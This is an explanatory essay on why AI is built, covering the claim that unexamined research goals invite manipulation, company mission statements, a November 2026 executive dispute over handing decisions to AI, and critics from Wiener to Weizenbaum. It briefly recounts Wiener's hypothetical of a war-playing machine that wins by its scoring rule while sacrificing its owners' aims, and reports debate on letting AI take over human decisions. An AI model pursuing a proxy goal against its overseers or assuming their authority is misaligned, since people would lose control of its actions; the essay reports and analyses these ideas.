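# Why the purposes of AI development deserve scrutiny, and how unexamined goals can leave researchers open to manipulation

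## What does it mean to ask what AI is for?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly about methods, such as how to train a model, make it faster or more accurate, or stop it from failing. A smaller body of writing in computer science, philosophy and the social study of science is about what the technology is for, who decides that, and what happens to a research field that never decides it openly. Some of these writers think such a field is easier for companies, armed forces, funders and political movements to use for their own ends. In the position paper *AI for Just Work*, Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025), three computer scientists at Simon Fraser University in Canada, state this worry directly and say that their colleagues constantly ask "how" to develop AI but rarely ask "why".

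Medical image synthesis illustrates the difference. A synthesis system learns the statistical patterns in real scans and then generates new ones, for example from a text description, another kind of scan, or an outline of the organs and tumours to include. *Ethical Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons for building one: larger training sets, substitutes for missing data, and protection of patients' privacy. A team can answer the "how" questions by experiment: which type of generator works best, how close its pictures come to real ones, and whether a diagnostic program scores higher after training on them.

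The "why" questions concern whether the problem needs solving at all, whether a cheaper remedy or none would do as well, whose interests the system serves, and who could be harmed. Researchers can't answer these questions from test scores. Image generators tend to underrepresent rare cases, so a diagnostic program trained on synthetic scans could improve on its test set while getting worse for patients whose disease looks unusual. A team that had asked only "how" would record this as a success. Asking "why" need not lead researchers to reject a technology. Jin, Sinha and colleagues themselves see good uses for synthetic images, such as suggesting new medical hypotheses for doctors to check against real patients.

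### Four levels of purpose

"Why do we develop AI?" is an ambiguous question. Jin's talk slides, *Constructing a Different Imagination Beyond "AI Outperforming Humans"*, list a dozen possible answers, including "I do it for my career & money", freeing people from labour, understanding the human mind, conquering cancer and climate change, and making profit for those in charge of the technology. A single project could fit most of these answers at once because they belong to different levels.

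| Level of purpose | Question | In the imaging example |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's motive | Why does this person do the work? | Curiosity, a doctorate, a salary |
| A project's task | What should the system do? | Produce scans good enough to train a diagnostic program |
| The field's shared goal | What counts as progress among those who judge the work? | Higher scores, more realistic pictures, newer methods |
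| The end served | What does whoever pays for or deploys the result get from it? | Earlier diagnosis, a product to sell, a smaller wage bill |

People who confuse the levels misunderstand each other. A critic says that AI research serves employers at the expense of workers, and a researcher truthfully replies that she works on brain tumours. Both can be right, because we can infer little from her motive about who will buy the system, and nothing about her character from the buyer's plans. Even the last row can split in two, as when a public funder pays for the research and a private clinic deploys it.

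Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh criticize the field's shared goal. They argue that a community is more than a collection of individuals, and they borrow an explanation from the sociologist Allan Johnson, who wrote that social systems lay out "paths of least resistance". Anyone who reads the rules of Monopoly can tell how the game will go without having met the players. Similarly, researchers with different private hopes may produce rather uniform work, because that work wins grants and passes peer review.

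### The imagination of AI

They call a shared answer to the "why" question an imagination of AI, meaning the "general vision, frame, and mindset" that people bring to the technology's prospects. The idea has a history in social science. The philosopher Charles Taylor used "social imaginary" for the tacit common sense of a society in a given period. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and politics, adapted the term to technology in a study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. According to a blog post by Nerlich (2015), they wanted to explain how a country's sense of national identity relates to its large technical projects.

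That first version was about nations. *Shaping the future*, a review of the concept by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, describes how Jasanoff redefined sociotechnical imaginaries in a 2015 book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which companies, social movements and professional societies could have too. One can look for each part of this definition in AI. Many people hold the vision, whatever any one of them hopes in private. Grant calls, reviewing criteria and benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare their systems) keep it in place. People perform it in keynote speeches and product launches.

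A field can contain several such visions at once. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's picture of AI as a threat to human survival, a manifesto's claim that more technology can solve any material problem, and a justice-based vision of AI built with communities. Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh accept that visions vary but think one crowds out the rest. They call it the mainstream imagination of AI, and its goals are progress, performance, productivity and replacing human work.

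Matthew Paskins (2017), reviewing *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, complained that Jasanoff and Kim leave it unclear how deeply an imaginary shapes thought. For Taylor, at least some imaginaries change what people are able to imagine, whether they like it or not. If the goals of AI research work at that depth, a panel discussion will do little to change them, but if they are closer to a manifesto, people can argue about them. Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh describe imagination as a "deep and unconscious" frame of thinking, yet they set out to write a new one from three explicit assumptions.

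### The argument, and the meaning of manipulation

They make the case about manipulation in a couple of sentences and leave most of the steps unstated. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Shared goals decide what the field funds, measures and publishes.
2. The field has not examined its goals openly.
3. Some parties gain from particular goals and can promote them.
4. People are less likely to notice or resist a goal that serves others if they have never examined it.

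The conclusion is that open reflection on goals would make the field harder to manipulate.

The meaning of "manipulation" matters a lot here, but the glossary in *AI for Just Work* doesn't define it. It defines power as an "asymmetric capacity to structure or alter the behavior of others", but that covers nearly every kind of influence. A better word for influence in general is "steering", which means changing what a community works on or believes, by any means, open or hidden. Plenty of steering is harmless, and some of it is welcome.

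Suppose a company sells software that generates synthetic scans. It could use open persuasion, publishing a case for synthetic data under its own name, with its evidence, and letting radiologists criticise it. It could also pay a laboratory to work on synthetic scans of rare tumours, on stated terms, and the laboratory might agree because it needs the money. This is ordinary funding, which changes what the laboratory does but may not change anyone's beliefs. Or the company could sponsor a benchmark on which its own type of generator does well, and researchers could come to treat the score as a neutral measure of medical progress. The word manipulation fits this last case because the company's influence works through researchers' failure to notice, or to weigh, its interest in the benchmark.

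A rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if everyone concerned knew who gained from it and took that into account. An honest argument should pass, and so should most grants. Influence can fail the test without anyone lying, and disclosure alone is not enough to pass, since researchers can read a funding statement and give it no thought. Some cases will remain unclear, such as a grant programme that is fully open with its recipients but so large that outsiders, who never see its terms, assume the topic is important on its merits.

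The distinction also separates three dangers that Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh mention together: suboptimal objectives, a distorted research agenda, and manipulation for unjust purposes. A field can pursue a poor goal out of habit, without anyone benefiting. Funders can distort an agenda openly. Only manipulation requires a hidden or neglected interest, and it is the only one of the three where asking who benefits helps much.

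### What would count as evidence

All four premises are empirical, although the second also contains a judgement about how much examination is enough.

Shared goals plausibly shape AI research. Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh say this happens through funding, career advancement, benchmarks and peer review. Supporting evidence would show a goal changing first, followed by a change in which grants succeed and which papers are accepted. If money or hardware shifts first and talk of goals follows, the goals are little more than a label for decisions made elsewhere, and examining them would change little.

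The claim that the field has left its goals unexamined is more doubtful. Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh rely partly on an analysis of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, which found values such as performance, efficiency and novelty. They also cite *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,778 researchers, as evidence that the field aims to surpass and replace people. But that survey collected predictions, and a researcher can expect machines to outperform human workers at every task while dreading that outcome.

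*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked more directly about attitudes. Its 4,260 respondents, surveyed in June and July 2024, gave a wide spread of views, and no single worry drew more than 11% of them. But researchers do have opinions about what the field should aim for. A majority of respondents thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. The paper also cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.

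Still, respondents can tick a box about a goal without examining it openly. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to describe their biggest worry in their own words, 3.2% named profit-driven development and 0.9% named the norms or direction of AI research. The format keeps such figures low, since most people gave a single worry. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, adds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which in practice means after somebody has chosen the goals. The sample is also skewed, as 7.6% of those invited responded and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey supports a weaker version of the premise, that many researchers have doubts about who sets the agenda but have not discussed them collectively.

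Some parties clearly gain from particular AI goals, but it is a further claim that they promote those goals in order to gain. Correa da Silva (2025) argues in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* that interest groups have used the results of AI research as "raw material" for visions of the future that steer decisions their way. He particularly blames a small set of organisations that profit from heavy use of computing. Evidence for this claim could come from grant conditions, internal documents, or records of who chose a benchmark and why. The case would be weaker if a goal was already popular before its present sponsors arrived, and there is some evidence of this. Correa da Silva himself recounts that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, already aimed to simulate every feature of intelligence. Google and OpenAI were founded decades later,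 so they may have amplified this ambition but did not invent it.

The premise that unexamined goals are harder to resist has the least support. Riek and Irani (2025) work from a similar idea. They borrow "inoculation" from labour organising, where people hear the common ideas that mask unequal power together with the counter-arguments. But they use it to structure a literature review and do not test it experimentally. A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers suggestive evidence. In it, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and those who did were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Someone who thinks a goal is inevitable has little reason to ask whom it serves. But enthusiasm for AI could also explain both answers, and the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

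A proper test would take some research groups through a structured review of their purposes, leave others alone, and then offer all of them an attractive sponsored agenda. The premise would gain support if the reviewed groups spotted the sponsor's interest more often and refused or renegotiated more often, and lose support if they accepted at the same rate as the others but gave better reasons.

A doctoral student may see exactly whose interest a benchmark serves and still work on it because they need a publication by spring. Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh themselves hold that the system has more influence than the individual, so private reflection should achieve little. They seem to recognise this, since they call for changes to funding, peer review and career advancement as well as for more thought. Their conclusion is much more plausible if "reflection" means a collective process with some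 power over those arrangements.

Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh claim only that lack of reflection "may" make the community vulnerable; they do not say that anyone has manipulated it. Of the four works they cite at that point, two concern the goals of AI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues for specific and plural goals in place of a single distant one, and an essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson discusses the pursuit of human-like AI. The other two are books about the soda industry's part in obesity science and drug companies' part in medicine. In an appendix, Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh make the comparison through a series of questions, asking how AI researchers can be certain that they are not repeating the same mistakes.

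An analogy like this can show that an interested party can steer a science while honest people keep working in it, but not that this is happening in AI, or that more reflection would have protected the other fields. The cases also differ substantially, because soda companies had to influence obesity research from outside, by collaborating with academics, whereas technology companies build the largest AI models themselves and employ many of the researchers. In AI, the interested party and the community it might manipulate are therefore often the same people.

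## What answers have been given to the question of why we build AI?

The answers fall roughly into eight groups. People often give several at once, but the groups differ in what would count as success and who would benefit. Each depends on a factual assumption that could be wrong.

| Answer | What would count as success | Who gains most directly | What would show it to be mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
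| To understand minds | A theory, tested in machines, of how people and animals think | Science, and later medicine and teaching | Machines perform well by means that explain nothing about minds |
| To solve scientific and medical problems | Checked discoveries, and treatments that reach patients | Patients, researchers, patent owners | The real obstacles are political or practical, so discoveries change little |
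| To raise productivity and take over human work | More output from less labour | Owners and customers, and workers if they get a share | Output barely rises, or most people end up worse off |
| To extend what people can do | People with AI achieve what neither could alone | Users, and workers whose skills gain value | AI alone outperforms a person using it, or users lose their skills |
| To gain commercial or national power | A lasting lead over rivals | Shareholders, or one state | Rivals catch up, or the race leaves everyone less secure |
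| To transform or succeed humanity | Minds greater than ours, merged with us or separate | The new minds, if their lives go well | The new minds feel nothing, or value nothing worth having |
| To serve a named community or value | The community judges itself better off by its own standards | That community | Its members would not choose the system, or can't control it |
| Someone will build it anyway | No aim, so no measure of success | Whoever is already building | The others would have stopped if they could have agreed to |

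### Other ways of sorting the answers

In a 2019 paper, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction on intelligent machines and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work and fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will gratify their desires and fear that they will then lose interest in one another. They also hope for power over their enemies and fear an uprising by the machines that gave it to them. Cave and Dihal thought that a hope turns into a fear mainly when humans lose control.

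The scheme describes what people want from finished machines, so it has no obvious place for motives such as curiosity about minds or the belief that someone will build AI anyway. It does explain why the same future, such as the end of paid work, can seem like a promise to one person and a threat to another.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people frame AI. They used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, then interviewed 57 AI professionals about those topics, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring debates. The first was about method, whether designers specify what an AI does or its abilities emerge from training at enormous scale. The second was about whether the result is a passive tool or something like a mind. The third was about the morality of using AI, mainly whether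 to speed up or slow down.

Someone can have a firm view about how fast AI should develop and no view about where it should lead. So the finding fits the complaint by Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh that the field neglects the "why" question. The fit is only loose, because the researchers chose the three headings themselves and held the last interviews in 2023.

Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh reduce the justification for the mainstream vision of AI to four statements: advanced AI may solve very hard problems, including its own flaws; it can replace people, freeing them from toil; the resulting productivity will make humanity prosperous; and when harm occurs, bad actors are usually the cause. They admit that four statements can't capture everyone's ideas, but the list shows how speakers combine answers. Curing disease and replacing workers are separate aims, and someone who hears them as a single promise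 may accept layoffs in order to get cures.

### Company mission statements

OpenAI has publicly revised its answer. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and committed the company to making it benefit everyone. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the mission to "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" but says more about who will hold power. Altman writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants to spread "truly general AI" as widely as it can. His five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026), a news report, summed up the change as less about AGI and more about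 power.

The new text has no equivalent to the charter's 2018 promise that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. In 2026 Altman expects only "periods" in which OpenAI must collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. He does not say whether the old promise still holds. Under "adaptability" he also reserves the right to change course, for example by trading some of people's empowerment for more resilience.

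He has also changed how he talks about people. The Nation (2026) compares a May 2026 post, in which he wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them", with a 2017 blog post, in which he argued that merging with machines was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence. The two can be reconciled, since a person who merges with a machine is in some sense augmented, but few readers of the 2026 post would guess that he had once argued for merging.

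Microsoft's general mission is "empowering every person and organization to achieve more", and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) repeats this mission for the age of AI. Since late 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has added the word "humanist". According to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, he announced a team to build superintelligence that would be subordinate and controllable and keep people "at the top of the food chain". In a Bloomberg interview that December, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he pledged to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us" and called this a novel position in the industry.

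The company followed this with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide models from 2027 and to keep the development of superintelligence under meaningful human control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for the models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft bans certain actions and promotes a "humanist" mindset, and the company asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

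Bans on particular actions are more specific than most mission statements, and outsiders could test a model against them, but they do not give a reason to build it. "Human control" specifies who decides, and those people could use the model for any aim in the table, including replacing their staff.

The other large developers have described their purposes differently. Anthropic's legal purpose, as a public benefit corporation, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders of DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, used to describe a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. In a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a superintelligence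 to use for their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who would automate all valuable work centrally.

Almost all of these statements name humanity as the beneficiary, which makes them hard to disagree with. The goal is also nearly impossible to fail, because almost any product benefits somebody. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* reads OpenAI's principles as a defence of its business decisions, and Altman's text gives some support for this. He says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and builds data centres around the world, out of a belief in universal prosperity. A company that only wanted to dominate its market might do the same things, so one way to tell the two apart is to look for cases in which the company gave something up for its mission. Altman writes, for instance, that democratic processes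 should settle key decisions about AI, but he describes no procedure by which an outside body could overrule OpenAI.

### Understanding minds, and solving problems

Understanding the mind is among the field's oldest motives, though the companies' statements hardly mention it. AI can progress without advancing this goal, as chess shows. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that people once took skill at chess as a good measure of intelligence, but largely dropped the test after engines beat the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves. The project succeeded as engineering, but people who had hoped to learn how a grandmaster thinks gained much less from it.

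Solving scientific problems is a more forgiving aim, because a correct proof or a working drug is useful however a machine found it. The art scholar Klowden and the mathematician Tao wrote that deep mathematical conjectures were still beyond a fully autonomous AI. This was out of date by November 2026, but their concern about what such success would mean has become more pressing. They expect mathematicians to encounter more proofs that come without the reasoning people need to discover and understand them. Such proofs are enough if the aim is to have the theorem, but much of the work remains if the aim is for people to understand more.

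Jin and colleagues object to this answer on other grounds. They argue that a solution must fit the cause of a problem, and that the right solution may not be technical. This objection is strong for inequality, where people disagree about who should have what, but weak for a cancer that nobody knows how to treat. So it is better to judge the answer one problem at a time than for AI as a whole.

### Taking over work, and extending people

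Musk gave a plain statement of the replacement answer when he told the British prime minister that "there will come a point where no job is needed" (quoted in Autor 2024, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*). David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI to let more workers do expert tasks. Klowden and Tao likewise want tools that expand human thought. By 2026 the companies mostly talk this way too. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes AI as helping people pursue "their own goals" while remaining under human control.

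It can be hard to tell which of the two answers a product serves. In September 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). One could accurately describe this as engineers building far more than they used to, or as a machine taking over most of what an engineer did. The difference will show in whether the company still needs its engineers and whether they still understand what they are building.

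Anthis and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that pooled dozens of experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than AI alone. Only a few experiments found a team that beat both. The tasks were specific, and some people may become better partners with practice. But where this pattern holds, an employer who cares only about the result has a reason to remove the person, and a tool sold as an extension of workers becomes a replacement for them. People who hold the "extend" answer therefore need to say whether they'd keep a person involved even when the AI would perform better alone.

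### Power, and what comes after people

Almost no company says its purpose is commercial power, although public companies do have to make money. Governments speak more openly about wanting a lead over rivals, especially in the competition between the United States and China. This is the only aim in the table that its supporters cannot all achieve, because only one side can lead. People in the industry disagree about it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, told Berruezo (2026) that people should not think of AI as a race.

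The idea that machines will succeed us is harder to attribute to anyone as a goal, because people who predict it may not want it. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, and that he supports technology that links brains to computers to keep people ahead. Such a forecast is not a purpose, but it can guide what people do in the same way if they plan around it.

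Ball thinks this has already happened. He uses the term "silent consensus" for the AI industry's assumption that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He told a Harvard audience that people share this assumption because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball detests the idea and offers "a man expanded" in its place. He argues that anyone who held the consensus five or ten years ago, on hearing what today's AI can do, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is evidence against the speed of the forecast, but only weak evidence about the eventual outcome. Ball concedes that companies run by AI could prove him wrong if they begin to beat human competitors. He published the lecture on OpenAI's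 website as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are his own.

### Serving a named community

Some researchers start with particular people and ask what AI could do for them. Abundant Intelligences, an international programme led by Indigenous researchers, aims to design AI from Indigenous knowledge systems rather than from the usual idea of intelligence as a general ability to outperform others. Jin and colleagues' "AI for just work" also takes this approach, starting with fair treatment of workers and deriving technical choices from that.

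Researchers can ask the community whether a project of this kind has failed, which is easier than finding out whether AI has benefited humanity. But it can be difficult to decide who speaks for the community's members, and what to do when their interests clash with those of people outside. Naming a beneficiary also does not make a purpose just, since a firm's shareholders are a named community too. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already pursue visions of this sort, under labels such as "AI for Good", but think they remain marginal in the field.

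### "Someone will build it anyway"

People at AI companies often explain their work by pointing to what their competitors are doing. Klowden and Tao compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow, careful pace to a reckless race. Each gains by racing if the other slows down, and falls behind if it slows down while the other races. Both therefore race, and end up with the outcome they both like less. According to Klowden and Tao, this pressure has led organisations to adopt AI before asking why anyone should develop it.

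The argument can be sound without giving a purpose for building AI. It would justify joining a race to build anything, including a weapon that every participant wished did not exist. Some people add a purpose by arguing that the technology will be safer if careful people build it first. This assumes that the careful developer behaves differently from the others and does not speed them up by taking part, and both assumptions can be checked.

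The premise that others will go ahead depends partly on what people believe about one another. Rhodes (2026) observes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that company leaders say only government can slow them down, that government leaves the pace to the market, and that both say they cannot stop because of China, so each excuse relies on the others. A prisoner's dilemma also stops being a reason to race once the players can make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). ABC News reported that month in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that calls for a coordinated slowdown had divided the industry. So at least some people in the race wanted a way to slow it, though nobody had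 shown that one would work.

James O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders promote a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Some leaders surely believe this story, but it benefits them either way, because a public that believes it is more likely to trust them with the technology.

### The dispute of November 2026

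In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. On 25 November Madison Mills reported on the news site Axios that executives outside Anthropic objected to "a common view inside Anthropic" that people should let such systems take over some of their decisions. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and later in the report she attributed the view to "some employees", which is a weaker claim.

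She also drew on Amodei's public statements. In a February interview he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think makes sense to reward. Mills notes that he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

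Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither rival named a company. At a conference that month, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", using Altman's phrase. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed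 views. He would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and slower deployment where people need time to adapt to losing jobs. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He complains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) that they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The charge is plausible, since their companies also sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. But Amodei had a commercial interest too. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he wrote.

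Amodei and Altman gave nearly the same answer on governance. The conflict arises in cases between governing a country and driving a car. An AI might, for example, decide which patients get intensive care and save more lives than doctors do. Someone who builds AI to solve medical problems would keep a doctor's veto only as long as it improved the results. Mills reports that people who favour handing over control reason this way, using self-driving cars as their example. Someone who builds AI to extend what people can do would see the doctor's authority as part of the aim, and would accept some loss of accuracy to keep it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, took this second position further when he told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His objection does not depend on how well the machines perform.

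Distinguishing governance from tasks does not settle such cases, because allocating hospital beds is both. Many small delegations could also add up to a large one. Alongside the dispute, Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that people may stop understanding finance, politics and science. They would then keep their formal authority but be unable to use it. A week later, Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the transfer of key decisions across society was approaching.

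### How people cooperate without agreeing on ends

People with different answers can work together without trouble until a case like the hospital forces a choice. Amodei gives the example of an AI that designs cancer drugs. A biologist might join such a project to understand tumours, an oncologist to find a treatment, and investors to make a return. A ministry might support it to build up a national drug industry, and a manager might expect it to reduce the need for chemists. They all want the next version of the model to work better, so they can agree on this month's tasks without discussing their reasons.

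The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a practical step without settling the principle behind it. Large societies depend on such agreements. If researchers in a field insisted on agreeing on a common purpose first, they might never start anything. They would also exclude people with unusual reasons for doing the work, who sometimes have the best ideas.

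This arrangement causes trouble when the team has to choose between aims. It could publish the model, which helps other scientists and possibly the patients, or keep it secret, which protects the investors and the ministry. It could work on a rare cancer with few paying customers or on a common one. It could require a chemist to approve every compound or let the system run alone. If the members have never discussed what the project is for, whoever controls the money or the computers will probably decide. The biologist and the oncologist will then find it hard to show that anyone has broken an agreement.

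## Have AI researchers asked what their work is for?

Researchers have argued about the purpose of their work since before AI had a name, and some of the field's founders wrote angry defences of that work. Jin and colleagues think the AI community should either examine the case for its mainstream goals or defend those goals against critics, and they write that "both aspects are currently missing". That would be wrong as a description of the field's history, though arguments that changed what the field did next are harder to find.

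### Wiener's two questions

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the war Wiener had worked on predicting the flight of aircraft so that guns could hit them. A researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime report, and Wiener refused because he expected the company to use it for guided missiles. He added that he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". The physicist Louis Ridenour, who had worked on wartime radar, replied in the same magazine that spring. He argued that scientists had no special duty to prevent war beyond that of other citizens.

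Few people followed Wiener. From the early 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the AI work at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name in the Dartmouth proposal, wrote decades later that he had chosen the term partly to escape association with Wiener's subject, cybernetics, and so avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

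Wiener returned to the subject of purpose in a 1960 article on automation in *Science*. He imagined a machine that learns war as a game, with a rule for scoring victories. It might win by that rule while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including their country's survival. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous draughts program, published a refutation four months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer.

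Samuel's reply worked well for programs in which a person had written every step. It works less well for systems whose abilities emerge from training, and Wiener's worry has come back as the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue what people really want. Some respondents to the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* read a version of this problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Of these, 41% called it very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other AI problems.

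Wiener's refusal in 1947 was about who would use his work, while his warning in 1960 was about whether a machine would do what its users meant. A missile that hits the target its owner chose has no alignment problem, but Wiener would still have refused to help build it. Alignment has become a research area with its own benchmarks and budgets. The question of who will use the work is less established in technical research, which has often left it to the individual's conscience.

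### Lighthill on why people build robots

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. His report appeared in 1973 with several replies. Lighthill saw a clear use for advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and for computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much more critical of work on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to link these two areas. He thought it had produced little and had no good purpose of its own.

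He then wondered why people did it anyway. He suggested that science fiction had given the public an appetite for robots, and that some people were serving it. He also suggested, though he called the idea highly uncertain, that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. His evidence was that the robots of the day lived in a child's world of games, puzzles and towers of blocks.

McCarthy had a better reply to Lighthill than dismissing the whole report because of that passage. He objected that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the field's main scientific activity, which was to study information and problem solving in general, apart from any application and from how animals or people do it. Another respondent, Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh, thought AI mattered chiefly for what it could teach us about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for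 the larger enterprise. The field's defenders therefore gave different answers to the question of what AI was for.

This dispute led the research council to cut its support for AI, and British AI research shrank to a few universities until the government put new money into computing in the 1980s. In the 2020 article *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found that the council had given the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. The council, which had an interest in the outcome, therefore helped shape the examination of AI's purposes that influenced its funding decision.

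Such episodes gave researchers a reason to keep quiet about distant aims. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much. The community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over that role. On this account, the silence came partly from scientific caution. A researcher who had seen colleagues lose grants after making grand promises might well prefer to discuss measurable results, such as error rates.

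### Weizenbaum and the military

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. He thought a judge or a therapist needs an understanding that comes only from living a human life. He also asked about the purpose of speech recognition, then a large project with military funding. He found that its proposed uses included ships and weapons that obey spoken commands, and he feared it would be used to monitor telephone calls automatically.

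McCarthy reviewed the book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* and called it "moralistic and incoherent". His most serious objection was that moralizing that is "both vehement and vague" invites authoritarian abuse, presumably because whoever holds power can fill in the details. Anyone who asks a field to examine its purposes has to deal with this objection, since somebody must decide which purposes fail. The later history of speech recognition gives each man some support, since the technology has brought captions to deaf people and dictation to people who cannot type, but intelligence agencies also use it.

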